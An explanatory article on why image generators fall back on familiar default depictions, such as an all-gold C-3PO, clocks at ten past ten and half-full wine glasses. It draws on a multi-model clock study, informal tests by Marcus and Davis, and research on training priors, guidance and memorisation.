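# Why image generators fall back on canonical depictions, and how to steer them away

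## What does it mean for an image generator to fall back on a canonical depiction?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known early models (OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) date from 2022. By November 2026, people were making about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to company figures reported in CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Through several generations, these models have tended to return the most familiar version of a subject, sometimes even when the prompt asks for a different one.

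A user asks an image generator for C-3PO, the humanoid robot from the *Star Wars* films, with a blue left arm and everything else as usual. The generator returns a polished, well-lit image of a droid that is gold from head to foot, including both arms. The user tries again with "the left arm is BLUE" and gets another gold droid, this time in front of a blue wall. This exchange is an illustration, not a measured result, but anyone who has used an image generator for a few hours will probably recognise it.

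C-3PO's canonical depiction, the version that most pictures of him show, is an all-gold droid, although he has a silver lower leg in the original films and a red arm in *The Force Awakens*. The all-gold version is also the model's default, meaning the model draws it when the prompt doesn't specify a feature and may still draw it when the prompt specifies something else.

### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

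Developers train these models on captioned pictures, mostly scraped from the web. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, holds more than 5 billion image-text pairs. A model learns from these pairs which shapes, colours and arrangements go with which words. It can learn that C-3PO is gold without anyone writing that rule, because his name repeatedly appears with pictures of gold droids.

Most generators work by diffusion. In training, as The Conversation explains, the software adds random noise to the pictures and the model learns to recover them by removing it. To make a new picture, the system starts from nothing but noise. The model estimates which part of the speckle is noise, the system takes a little of it away, and the two steps repeat until an image remains. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones the fine detail. (Most systems do all this on a compressed version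 of the image and convert it to pixels at the end.)

Without a prompt, that procedure would produce a plausible picture of no particular subject. The prompt steers it through the text encoder, which turns words into numbers the image component can use at every step. Diffusion systems usually add a setting called guidance. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the system pushes the picture away from the second and toward the first, further than the prompt alone would have taken it. More guidance generally makes pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less from one to the next.

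Random noise contains no information about the droid, so its appearance has to come from the prompt or from training. Training supplies the prior, which is how probable each appearance is before any specific instruction is applied. For the name "C-3PO", the prior probably assigns nearly all of the probability to gold, and the words "blue left arm" have to shift it.

Newer systems join the image generator to a language model. When ChatGPT used DALL-E 3, the language model wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate generator. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced this with image generation that its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as "embedded natively" in the GPT-4o model. OpenAI says the model is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the text and the pieces already in place, much as a language model produces a sentence. heise online's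 *Image generator from GPT-4o* contrasted this with diffusion but warned that its analysis rested partly on assumptions. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that the system is a hybrid in which a diffusion model finishes an autoregressive draft.

Newer image generators add further steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and live web search, and Mediasat's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sharper Photo Editing* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Image, launched in July 2026, checks and corrects its own outputs. Such steps might help, since a system that compares the finished droid with the prompt could catch the gold arm. But these systems still learn what things look like from existing pictures, and they still fall back on defaults.

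### A filled gap, an overridden instruction, a missing ability

"It didn't draw what I wanted" covers several different failures, and only some of them involve a default.

Image generators sometimes fall back on a canonical depiction when the prompt leaves out a detail. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this attribute hallucination and gives the example of "a wedding cake", a prompt that may well produce a tall, tiered, white cake every time. A picture of a cake has to have some colour, so a model that didn't fill in missing details would be useless. Users can reasonably complain that it fills them in the same way each time, but they can often fix this by asking for a different cake.

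Image generators sometimes produce the default even when the prompt asks for something else. Contributors to *Why can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, asked for a left-handed guitarist and a left-handed writer but could not get them. One wondered whether the training data mostly showed right-handed people. These accounts are anecdotal, but *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) reports the same problem in controlled tests with clocks, which show ten past ten even when the prompt gives another time.

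This overridden instruction has something close to a formal definition. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, consider a prompt that names an object $A$ and an attribute $b$, say "Earth" and "purple". The model has omitted the attribute when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_t \mid A, b)\;\|\;p_\theta(x_t \mid A)\big) \approx 0.$$

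Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over such pictures, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much one distribution differs from another. In plain words, the model produces the same pictures whether or not the prompt contains "purple".

The formula detects only total failure. In one of the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion 3.0 produces the colour yellow but fails to apply it to the Earth. Such pictures differ from ordinary pictures of the Earth, so the divergence may not be near zero, even though the image still doesn't match the prompt. The formula also doesn't show why a prompt failed, because a word the text encoder can't interpret would produce the same near-zero value as a strong default.

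Telling these apart requires knowing what the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify the feature, and how often it follows explicit requests for that default and for its opposite. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both for social stereotypes, using 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene neutrally, then with the stereotype, then with its opposite. On neutral prompts, the model Qwen-Image depicted the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. Where its default was strongest, explicit requests succeeded 97% of the time for the stereotype and 54% for the opposite. Since the model draws the opposite about half the time when asked, a general inability to draw it can't fully explain the failures. The benchmark covers people, but the same design would work for droids.

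Sometimes an image generator fails because it can't do what the prompt asks, rather than because it falls back on a canonical depiction. A commenter on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) wanted a possum with five labelled body parts, but a typo or autocorrect changed "possum" to "posse". The model produced five men with "grossly misplaced" labels for hat, torso, belt and boots. No familiar picture shows a boot with the wrong label, so a canonical depiction doesn't explain the error. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a test of failure types in image generators, lists several other failures of this kind, including unreadable text and incorrect social relations.

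The same prompt can show one generator overriding an instruction with a default and another lacking the ability to follow it. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks every new generator for a spider silhouette without its left front leg. Google's Nano Banana drew eight legs, which looks like a default. ChatGPT Images 2.0 left out the wrong leg, and attempts to fix that produced a spider with five. It had moved away from the canonical eight legs but couldn't control which leg to leave out.

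The border also moves as models improve. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) informally retested odd anatomical requests on ChatGPT, which had failed on 11 examples in November 2024, with three tries at each. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those, plus one new problem, and succeeded in drawing a rabbit with four ears. So a failure on an old model is weak evidence about a current one, and success with rabbits doesn't show that a model will succeed with spiders.

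### A prototype is not a copy

An unwanted gold droid could be a close copy of a film still in the model's training data. Reproducing a particular training image closely is called memorisation, and a study covered in The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material* demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion and Imagen. It was rare in that study. Two of the researchers told Gizmodo that the team tried about 300,000 captions and found a memorisation rate of 0.03%.

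Defaults are far more common than copying. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), between 26% and 48% of the readable clocks from four generators showed ten past ten, although the requested times varied. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but copying at three in ten thousand is much too rare to explain a default at one in four.

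The user usually gets a prototype, the typical appearance a model has learned for a name or concept. Unlike a copy, which matches one training image, a prototype resembles thousands of them and need not match any. The droid may appear in a new pose and under new lighting, and still be gold all over because the pictures of him have that in common.

The two may be related, though. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* finds that models memorise samples made of common parts before rare, odd ones, even when every training sample is unique. If this carries over to pictures, removing duplicate files would not be enough to stop a model from memorising typical images. It may not carry over, because the experiment used artificial strings built from grammar-like rules, not pictures. The picture study is consistent with it in one respect, since removing duplicates reduced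 copying without ending it, and Imagen could reproduce images that occurred only once in its training set.

### What researchers call it

"Overrepresentation bias" is a handy phrase for a model's pull towards a depiction that is very common in its training data, but it is not a settled technical term. The phrase implies a cause, so anyone who uses it for a gold droid has already decided that the training data is at fault. It is also easy to confuse with "representation bias", which the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses to mean that a model's outputs favour some demographic groups over others.

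Papers on the problem usually refer to learned defaults or visual priors, though several have coined their own terms. Won and colleagues use "concept association bias" for a model's tendency to bind visual attributes so tightly to a concept that explicit instructions to the contrary have no effect. They find it strongest for "one-and-only" entities, which exist in a single canonical form, such as the Earth, the Mona Lisa and the Eiffel Tower. C-3PO seems to fit this description, but they tested only celestial bodies, landmarks and artworks, and only on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.0. They note that the bias is not harmful in itself, because it lets a model make a rich picture from a sparse description.

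*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) had already used their term for models that match images with text and do not generate anything. These models associate "lemon" with "yellow" so strongly that the word "yellow" can partly stand in for the fruit.

The term "prior lock-in" comes from *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual prompts, which ask for something contrary to how the subject normally looks or behaves. The hypothesis is that a model's picture of a thing becomes so entangled with its knowledge of how the world works that a stronger prior makes these prompts harder to follow. In the benchmark, models with better basic skills, such as Qwen-Image, do not always keep their advantage on the counterfactual tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but models differ in many ways besides the strength of their priors.

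The word "default" also needs some care. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses "default images" for the similar-looking pictures that Midjourney may produce when a prompt is vague and contains words it has no match for. The gold droid appears for nearly the opposite reason, because the model has seen the name so often.

### Why it matters

When an image generator keeps its default despite a plain instruction, many users lose control of the picture, because the prompt is their only way to direct it. An illustrator whose story depends on the blue arm may rephrase the prompt many times and still not get it. OpenAI has since added other controls, including a mode in which users sketch a layout they find hard to put into words, as Mediasat reports.

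Illustrations can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. A worksheet for children learning to tell the time is no use if the clock beside "twenty to four" shows ten past ten, and a guitar lesson for left-handers needs a left-handed guitarist. People notice an extra finger because it looks strange, but a default depiction looks right to anyone who hasn't read the prompt because it is the version they are used to seeing.

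Falling back on a canonical depiction also affects the overall stock of pictures. At billions of images a week, even a small share published online adds many gold droids to the web, where developers collect training pictures. Whether this measurably strengthens the defaults of later models depends on how much generated material developers filter out. Either way, less common versions, including the one with the silver leg, become a little harder for people to find.

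## How often do explicit instructions fail to move a default?

How often explicit instructions fail varies widely between image generators. The best measurements come from clocks, which generators tend to set at ten past ten. In October 2026 Cazzaniga, an independent researcher, asked 20 current models for clocks showing three other times. When the prompt gave the times in digits, a quarter of the clocks stayed at 10:10, 43% showed the right time, and the rest were wrong in other ways. Three models got every clock right from that prompt, and eleven never produced a picture with all of its clocks right.

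Clocks suit this question because the angles of the two hands show whether a clock reads 2:35, whereas people may disagree about whether a droid's arm is blue enough.

### Three clocks and four prompts

Each picture in the study contains three identical clocks in a row, which should show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. These times are far from 10:10 and from one another. The clocks are wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks, and the order of the times rotates between rounds, so no time gets an advantage from its place in the row. Every prompt describes the clocks in the same words, down to a short thick hour hand and a long thin minute hand. Only the request about the time changes:

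- **No time.** The prompt doesn't mention a time, which reveals the model's default.
- **Digits.** The prompt adds "Times, left to right: 2:35, 6:50, 11:20".
- **Words.** The prompt describes where each hand points. For 2:35, the hour hand is "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" and the minute hand is at the 7.
- **Words and a drawing.** The prompt keeps that description and adds a reference image, a picture attached to show the model what is wanted. Here it is a plain diagram of three dials, drawn by a script, with an instruction to copy only the hand angles.

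Cazzaniga ran the main study on 7 October 2026 through Magnific, a subscription platform that offers many companies' models. He sent the prompt without a time to all 52 models that accept a text-only request. He sent all four prompts to the 20 current models, except for two that can't take a general reference image. Each of the 20 made nine pictures per prompt (three kinds of clock, three rounds each), and Cazzaniga kept the first picture every time.

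Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then read the position of every hand. They had no information about each picture's generator, its prompt or the times it should show. Their readings led to the same verdict on 96% of the clocks. A Google model settled most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga settled the last few by eye.

A clock counts as right if the minute hand is within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. This is fairly lenient, since it accepts an hour hand that points straight at the nearest numeral. A picture counts as right only if all three of its clocks do.

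### What the written time changed

When the prompt didn't specify a time, 67% of the pictures from the 52 models had all three clocks at 10:10. The default doesn't seem to be fading as models improve. The share was 69% for the current models and 62% for the 32 older ones, although each older model made only three pictures.

These are the results for the 20 current models:

| What the prompt contained | Pictures | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
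|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 180 | no target | 69% | 74% |
| Time in digits | 180 | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hands described in words | 180 | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and a drawing | 162 | 75% | 2% | 5% |

The digits cut the share of clocks at 10:10 from 74% to 25%. But moving the hands away from the default is easier than moving them to the right place. Of the 309 clocks that were wrong with digits, only 136 showed 10:10. Most of the others showed an unrelated time, and in 26 cases the model had swapped the hour and minute hands. So the default accounts for a little under half of the wrong clocks, and the model's inability to place the hands correctly probably accounts for many of the rest.

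Describing the clock hands in words did not help, although people who struggle with an image generator often try a longer and more precise prompt. Cazzaniga compared words with digits on matched pictures (same model, same kind of clock, same round) and found a difference of -4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -10 to +1. The result covers only one kind of precision, though. "Seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" is a strange way to specify a time, and many people would find it harder to draw from than "2:35".

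The drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 points over digits (interval +28 to +45) and by 41 points over words alone (+33 to +49). The table shows a larger gap between digits and drawing, 41 points, because it includes two models that failed every time with digits and couldn't take the drawing, which the matched comparison leaves out.

The drawing's advantage is even larger under a stricter standard for the hands. With half the tolerance, 19% of pictures are right with digits, 17% with words and 69% with the drawing.

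It is less clear why the drawing worked. In some pictures the dials also became flatter and plainer, like the diagram. A plain dial may be easier to draw correctly, or easier for the AI readers to read, so part of the gain may not come from the hand angles. Cazzaniga suggests controls that would separate these effects, such as attaching the same diagram without hands, but has not run them. The study also has no condition that combines digits with a drawing.

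Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 current models that both platforms offer and twice as many rounds. On Higgsfield, 54% of pictures were fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The gain from the drawing over digits was smaller, at 22 points (+15 to +29), because several of these models had little room to improve. The same 12 models gave almost the same results on Magnific, so the findings don't depend on one platform or a chance result in one run. They could still depend on the choice of models. Cazzaniga's analysis suggests that with a different selection of similar models, the gain could range from 21 to 54 points on Magnific and from 8 to 39 on Higgsfield.

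### The right time in the wrong place

Before the main study, Cazzaniga ran a pilot on all 52 models, using an earlier version of the digits prompt once for each of three kinds of clock. Only 18% of the 152 usable pictures had all three clocks right. Twelve models set all nine of their clocks to 10:10 despite the requested times.

In six pilot pictures, the requested time appeared as text on the clock while the hands stayed at 10:10. The clearest examples came from ByteDance's Seedream 4 4K, which drew three watches with "2:35", "6:50" and "11:20" in their date windows and the hands of all three at 10:10.

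In these pictures, the model can't have missed the times in the prompt, because it printed them. It failed to convert a time such as "2:35" into angles for the clock hands. Six pictures are too few to show that this is the usual problem, and Cazzaniga says the study can't identify the mechanism.

### A strong default does not predict failure

An average of 34% describes hardly any of the 20 models. Eight of them produced 59 of the 61 fully correct pictures with digits, and eleven produced none. The results also show that the strength of a model's default is a poor guide to whether it will follow an instruction. This table gives the 12 models on Higgsfield, starting with the strongest default:

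| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested (of 54) | Pictures right with digits (of 18) | With words (of 18) | With words and a drawing (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 54 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Flux.3 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Seedream 5 Flash | 48 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 46 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 43 | 3 | 2 | 7 (of 17) |
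| Nano Banana 2 | 42 | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Recraft V4.1 | 37 | 0 | 0 | not possible |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 33 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Seedream 5 Pro and Ideogram 4.5 are the clearest examples. Seedream 5 Pro drew 46 of 54 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, but got all 18 pictures right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever drew 10:10 when the time was left open, but got none right when the times were given in digits. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the first two columns of numbers is about -0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

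So a default can be very strong and still do little harm. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws ten past ten when the prompt doesn't mention a time, but users can get another time by asking. Similarly, if a model draws an all-gold C-3PO when the prompt contains only his name, we can't tell from that whether it would draw a blue arm on request.

Results from Google's Nano Banana models suggest that developers can improve how well a model follows a requested time without much changing its default. Both models default heavily to 10:10, which appeared on all 54 of Nano Banana Pro's clocks and 46 of 54 from the newer Nano Banana 2.1. But when the prompt gave the time in digits, Nano Banana Pro got 3 of 18 pictures right and Nano Banana 2.1 got 16.

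Ideogram 4.5 has a different problem. It could hardly have been held back by a default that it rarely shows, and with the drawing it got 17 of 18 pictures right, so it can put the hands where they belong. It seems to lack a way of getting from a written time to an arrangement of hands. (Cazzaniga doesn't break down the wrong answers by model, so the pictures may hide some other pattern.)

The default was strongest in Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5, all run on Magnific. They set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a time in words. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine, so it could draw the requested times, but the text alone had not made it do so. The two Flux.2 models improved only to four and three out of nine.

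At the other extreme, OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst made 162 pictures in response to a requested time across the two platforms, and none of the clocks were wrong. Some current image generators can therefore draw a clock at a requested time, at least for the three times in the study.

The rates for single models are based on only 9 or 18 pictures per prompt, so small differences between them mean little. The study also has only one author, and nobody has yet checked a random sample of the clocks on which the AI readers agreed, so a mistake they both made would go unnoticed. All the prompts are in English, and the platforms may change a prompt before it reaches the model, in ways that outsiders can't see. In the study's favour, Cazzaniga published every picture, prompt and reading, along with a script that recomputes the results.

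### Why advertisements show ten past ten

Cazzaniga presumes that image generators learned to show 10:10 from photographs of watches and clocks, but the study doesn't test this. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*, date the 10:10 convention to the 1950s. In the 1920s and 1930s, watches in advertisements almost always showed 8:20.

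Watch hands set to 10:10 or 8:20 are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo visible, but at 10:10 they turn up like a smile and at 8:20 they turn down like a sad mouth. To test whether this matters, Karim and colleagues photographed 20 watches at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30 and showed the pictures to 46 people, who rated how each watch made them feel and how likely they were to buy it.

Watches at 10:10 gave people more pleasure than the same watches at either of the other times. They also made people more willing to buy than watches at 11:30 did, but the difference from 8:20 narrowly missed statistical significance. The supposedly sad 8:20 did no worse than 11:30 on either question. None of the participants noticed that the watches showed only three different times. (The effect on sales would probably be modest, as participants on average didn't want to buy any of the watches at any time of day.)

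In a second experiment, 23 people compared watches with drawings of faces and found that 10:10 looked much more like a smile than the other times did. This supports the smile theory but doesn't prove it. Karim and colleagues point out that people may just prefer lines that point upwards, as with a thumbs-up. The experiment, from 2017, also can't show what advertisers were thinking in the 1950s.

How consistently photographers follow the convention matters more for image generators than why they follow it. If photographs cause the default, a model trained only on 1930s watch advertisements should default to 8:20.

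### Four-eared rabbits and bicycles without wheels

Cazzaniga's results cover the models available on a single day. A longer but much rougher record of change over time comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI systems, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University.

In April 2022, the month OpenAI released DALL-E 2, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the model on 14 difficult prompts. For five of them, at least one of the ten resulting pictures was fully right. Prompts about the parts of objects were harder. That September, *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding* (Marcus, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion on requests such as a white bicycle with no wheels and one with green wheels. A month later, *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (Davis,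 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on ten more oddities, including a rabbit with four ears and a violin with strings but no bridge.

Together, the two sets contain 17 prompts. In 2022, only one of them worked even partly. That prompt, the least odd of the 17, was for a table with a glass top and wooden legs, and two of the four pictures were right.

Marcus and Davis (2024) repeated all 17 prompts in November 2024 on ChatGPT, which was then using DALL-E 3. They made the test easier by allowing three tries and explaining what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT failed 13 prompts, a count Davis later lowered to 11. Borderline pictures seem to explain at least part of the difference, since he came to regard a gold airplane with purple wings as "arguably correct".

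Several of the failures in the transcripts published as *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* look like canonical depictions overriding an instruction. The four-eared rabbit had two ears every time, and they just got larger with each try. The violin kept its bridge in three almost identical pictures, even though the text accompanying the second and third correctly described the strings as lying flat against the body. As with the times in the date windows, the request reached one part of the system but not the picture.

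Other failures in the same set had different causes. When Davis asked for a white bicycle with green wheels, the green spread to the seat and handlebars. That can't be a default, because few people have ever photographed a bicycle with those colours.

In July 2025 Davis ran the 17 prompts again, this time on GPT-4o's own image generation. It produced a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge, both on the first try. It also produced a bicycle on which only the wheels were green.

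Only four prompts still failed:

- An airplane with eagle's wings kept its ordinary wings as well.
- A coffee cup full of holes still held coffee.
- A bicycle with orange pedals showed only one pedal, even after Davis asked twice for the other.
- A bicycle with no wheels had a front wheel at first, and later tries got the chain wrong.

Only the airplane, and perhaps the first attempt at the bicycle, looks like a default overriding the prompt. The others involve physics, viewpoint and the way a chain fits together. ChatGPT also failed a new prompt from Davis, which asked for an ordinary bicycle from any angle that shows both pedals. The canonical bicycle has two pedals, so the problem there must have been drawing it.

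DALL-E 3 did only slightly better than DALL-E 2 had two years earlier, even with corrections allowed, but most of the failures then disappeared within eight months. The change of image generator in March 2025 is the obvious explanation, though developers could also have trained on similar requests, since the prompts had been public since 2022. Davis ran each prompt only once and judged the pictures himself, so the counts might change by a few with another run or another judge.

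The series seems to have stopped there, since the list of experiments in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* contained no later round as of May 2026. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus did a looser check, looking at labelled bicycles from a newer version of ChatGPT. They were better than his earlier examples but still had errors, such as a brake labelled as part of the frame. He also asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the image had a "rear brake" built into the rack, though he concedes that the average person couldn't draw that either.

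### The full glass of wine

The best-known example of this failure is the prompt for a glass of wine filled to the brim. Photographs usually show wine glasses about half full, and for a long time image generators rarely drew them any other way. A comment from Liverpool Hope University, *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, describes a half-filled glass "every single time" and attributes this to models relying on statistical probabilities instead of understanding what "full" means.

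The OpenAI forum thread *Why can't ChatGPT* records what users tried while ChatGPT still used DALL-E. One asked for a row of glasses, each fuller than the last, then for millilitre marks on the side. They then described a wine glass but called it a beer mug, avoiding the word "wine". Gross exaggeration finally worked. Another user had some luck asking for a souvenir glass at a Renaissance fair, presumably because people do fill those to the top.

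The workarounds took a lot of effort for a simple image of a glass of wine, and most of them avoid the words associated with the canonical picture.

The problem largely went away in ChatGPT with the new image generator of March 2025. Windows Central reported that a Reddit user had found ChatGPT could now draw a glass filled to the brim, and someone later proposed closing the forum thread because the new model had resolved the problem. Other models lagged behind, and in July 2025 a developer was still fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to produce full glasses.

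The evidence for newer models is thin and partly depends on what "full" means. *Follow Up*, a post about Google's Nano Banana 2 on the community site Skool, reports that a prompt for a "full glass of wine" produced one with space at the top, much as a restaurant would serve it. That is a reasonable reading of the prompt, so it isn't a clear case of an overridden instruction. A fair test would ask for wine level with the rim, as the post's next prompt did. All these reports describe single pictures that somebody chose to post, so they show that some models can now fill the glass, but not how often they succeed.

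### The newest models

In October 2026, TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* asked both systems for a desk with items that included a pocket watch showing 3:15. Nano Banana 2.1 set the watch to 3:00. This was a single picture, but it fits Cazzaniga's results, in which the same model got most times right and some wrong. It also shows that a wrong clock isn't always a default, since 3:00 is far from 10:10.

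OpenAI has since replaced the version that made no mistakes in the clock study. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced new Flare and Sunburst models on 4 November. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a new "complexity" setting for developers that controls how much the model plans before it draws. More planning might help with unusual requests, since the model could work out where a clock's hands go before drawing them.

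Early comparisons of current models don't test whether explicit instructions fail to move a default. On 4 December, the design software company Linearity ran four prompts once each through five models, including both versions of Images 2.6 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5. Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* reports that three of the five left out all the text requested for a poster. One of the three was Sunburst, which had written poster text for the company on other occasions. Current models therefore still sometimes ignore a plain instruction, but missing text doesn't show whether a default caused the failure. Cazzaniga's prompts and scoring script are public, and running them on these models would test this much better.

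## How does a picture repeated in the training data become the default?

A text-to-image model learns what C-3PO looks like and how often each version of him appears with his name. Matching those proportions minimizes its training error, so if nearly all the pictures captioned "C-3PO" show a gold droid, the model will nearly always draw a gold droid.

### A thousand pictures of one droid

At each training step, the model uses the caption to help estimate the noise in a noisy picture, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the squared error. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the formula for this error. With the caption $c$ included, it is

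$$\big\|\varepsilon - f_\theta\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t,\; c\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $a_t$ sets how much of the picture is still visible at step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the model's estimate. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training pictures that could have produced the noisy picture. Versions of a subject that appear more often in the training data count for more in that average.

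Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures captioned "C-3PO". In 990 he is gold all over, and in the other ten he has a red arm (these numbers are invented). When the noise is heavy enough to hide the arm, the model can predict its colour only from the caption, and the best estimate is 99% of the way from red to gold. A model that predicted a colour halfway between the two would have a smaller error on the ten red-armed pictures but a much larger one on the other 990.

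A new picture starts in this same state, as pure noise and a name. The model's first estimates point towards gold, but chance patterns in the noise tip a few pictures towards red before the colour settles. If the model has learned the proportions perfectly and sampling reproduces them, about ten in every 1,000 new pictures will have the red arm. Most users would never see one. Someone who makes four pictures has a 4% chance of getting at least one red arm, and would have to make 69 for an even chance.

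So a default can arise even if the model does exactly what its training asks of it.

### Why the red arm can become rarer still

Image generators don't usually sample faithfully. Most use guidance, which pushes a picture harder towards the prompt and can squeeze out rare versions. In an idealised form, guidance of strength $w$ changes the probability of a look $v$ to

$$p_w(v \mid c) \;\propto\; p(v)\left(\frac{p(v \mid c)}{p(v)}\right)^{w}.$$

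Here $p(v \mid c)$ is how common the look is among pictures with the caption, and $p(v)$ is how common it is among all pictures. The fraction measures how typical the look is of the caption. At $w = 1$, the generator produces each look as often as it appears with the caption, and higher values of $w$ favour more typical looks.

If the all-gold look and the red-armed look are equally common across all pictures, then at $w = 2$ the odds against the red arm rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, and 1,000 new pictures would contain on average 0.1 red arms instead of ten. But if the red arm is just as rare across all pictures as it is with the name, guidance doesn't change the odds. The real case is probably somewhere in between, since robots in general come in more colours than C-3PO does. Real systems also follow the formula only roughly, so it shows how a rare version could become rarer, but not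 by how much.

A small test by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan hints at this kind of exaggeration. For AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, written soon after Stable Diffusion's release, they used the model to make 20 pictures for each of four prompts about artificial intelligence. Over 90% of the pictures for each prompt contained humanoids. By comparison, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock-photo site Shutterstock contained humanoids or robots. Adding "in healthcare" or "in science" to the prompt barely helped, as only one picture in 20 then had anything to do with the field.

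Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that stock photos in the training data partly explain the robots, and point out that image generators sometimes reproduce even the stock-photo watermarks. The increase from 11 in 20 Shutterstock results to over 90% of Stable Diffusion's pictures would fit a model that exaggerates what it has learned. However, 20 results in an order chosen by Shutterstock are not a sample of Stable Diffusion's training data, where robots may have been more common. When Kapoor and Narayanan changed the prompt to "machine learning", the robots disappeared, although most of the new pictures were unusable. The default therefore seems to depend more on the phrase in the prompt than on the technology it describes.

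### What captions leave out

People who caption a picture rarely mention what everyone expects. A fan might write "C-3PO at the premiere" but probably not "C-3PO with two gold arms". In the invented example, 990 pictures show the gold, but perhaps only 20 captions mention it. The model can therefore learn to connect gold with the droid's name without learning that arm colour is something a prompt can change.

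Captions can also omit exceptions. If three of the ten red-arm captions mention the arm, the model gets three examples that link words about an arm's colour to a change in C-3PO's appearance. It learns from the other seven only that C-3PO's name alone occasionally goes with a red arm. There may be no examples of a blue arm, so the model has to combine what it has learned about C-3PO with what it has learned about blue arms on other figures. Current models can often do this, as the rabbit with four ears shows, but these captions include very few examples that pair C-3PO with a described change.

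This account of captions is reasoning rather than a measured result. The nearest measurement is in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, where Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked whether pictures match their captions in five open training sets. They searched the captions for 4,029 concepts, such as "hat" and "goldfish", and used an image-tagging model to look for the same concepts in the pictures. Depending on the dataset, 5% to 36% of the pairs had no concept in common.

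Many of these captions are alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image, and people often write it as a placeholder. But the measure counts a pair as matched if even one concept appears in both the image and the caption, so the caption "hat" matches a hat of any colour. The share of captions that leave out something visible must therefore be far higher than 36%, which is one reason some developers rewrite captions before training.

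### A hundred copies of one file

If the same picture keeps recurring in the training data, rather than different pictures with the same look, the model may also memorise that picture.

Nasr and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion for such copies in the study behind the 0.03% memorisation rate reported by Gizmodo. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures from a training set of 160 million and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in total. Different random noise should normally produce different images, so they suspected a copy whenever at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. A strict pixel comparison with the training pictures confirmed 94 copies. The paper reports 109 in total after a check by eye, although the 13 extra copies it mentions would make 107.

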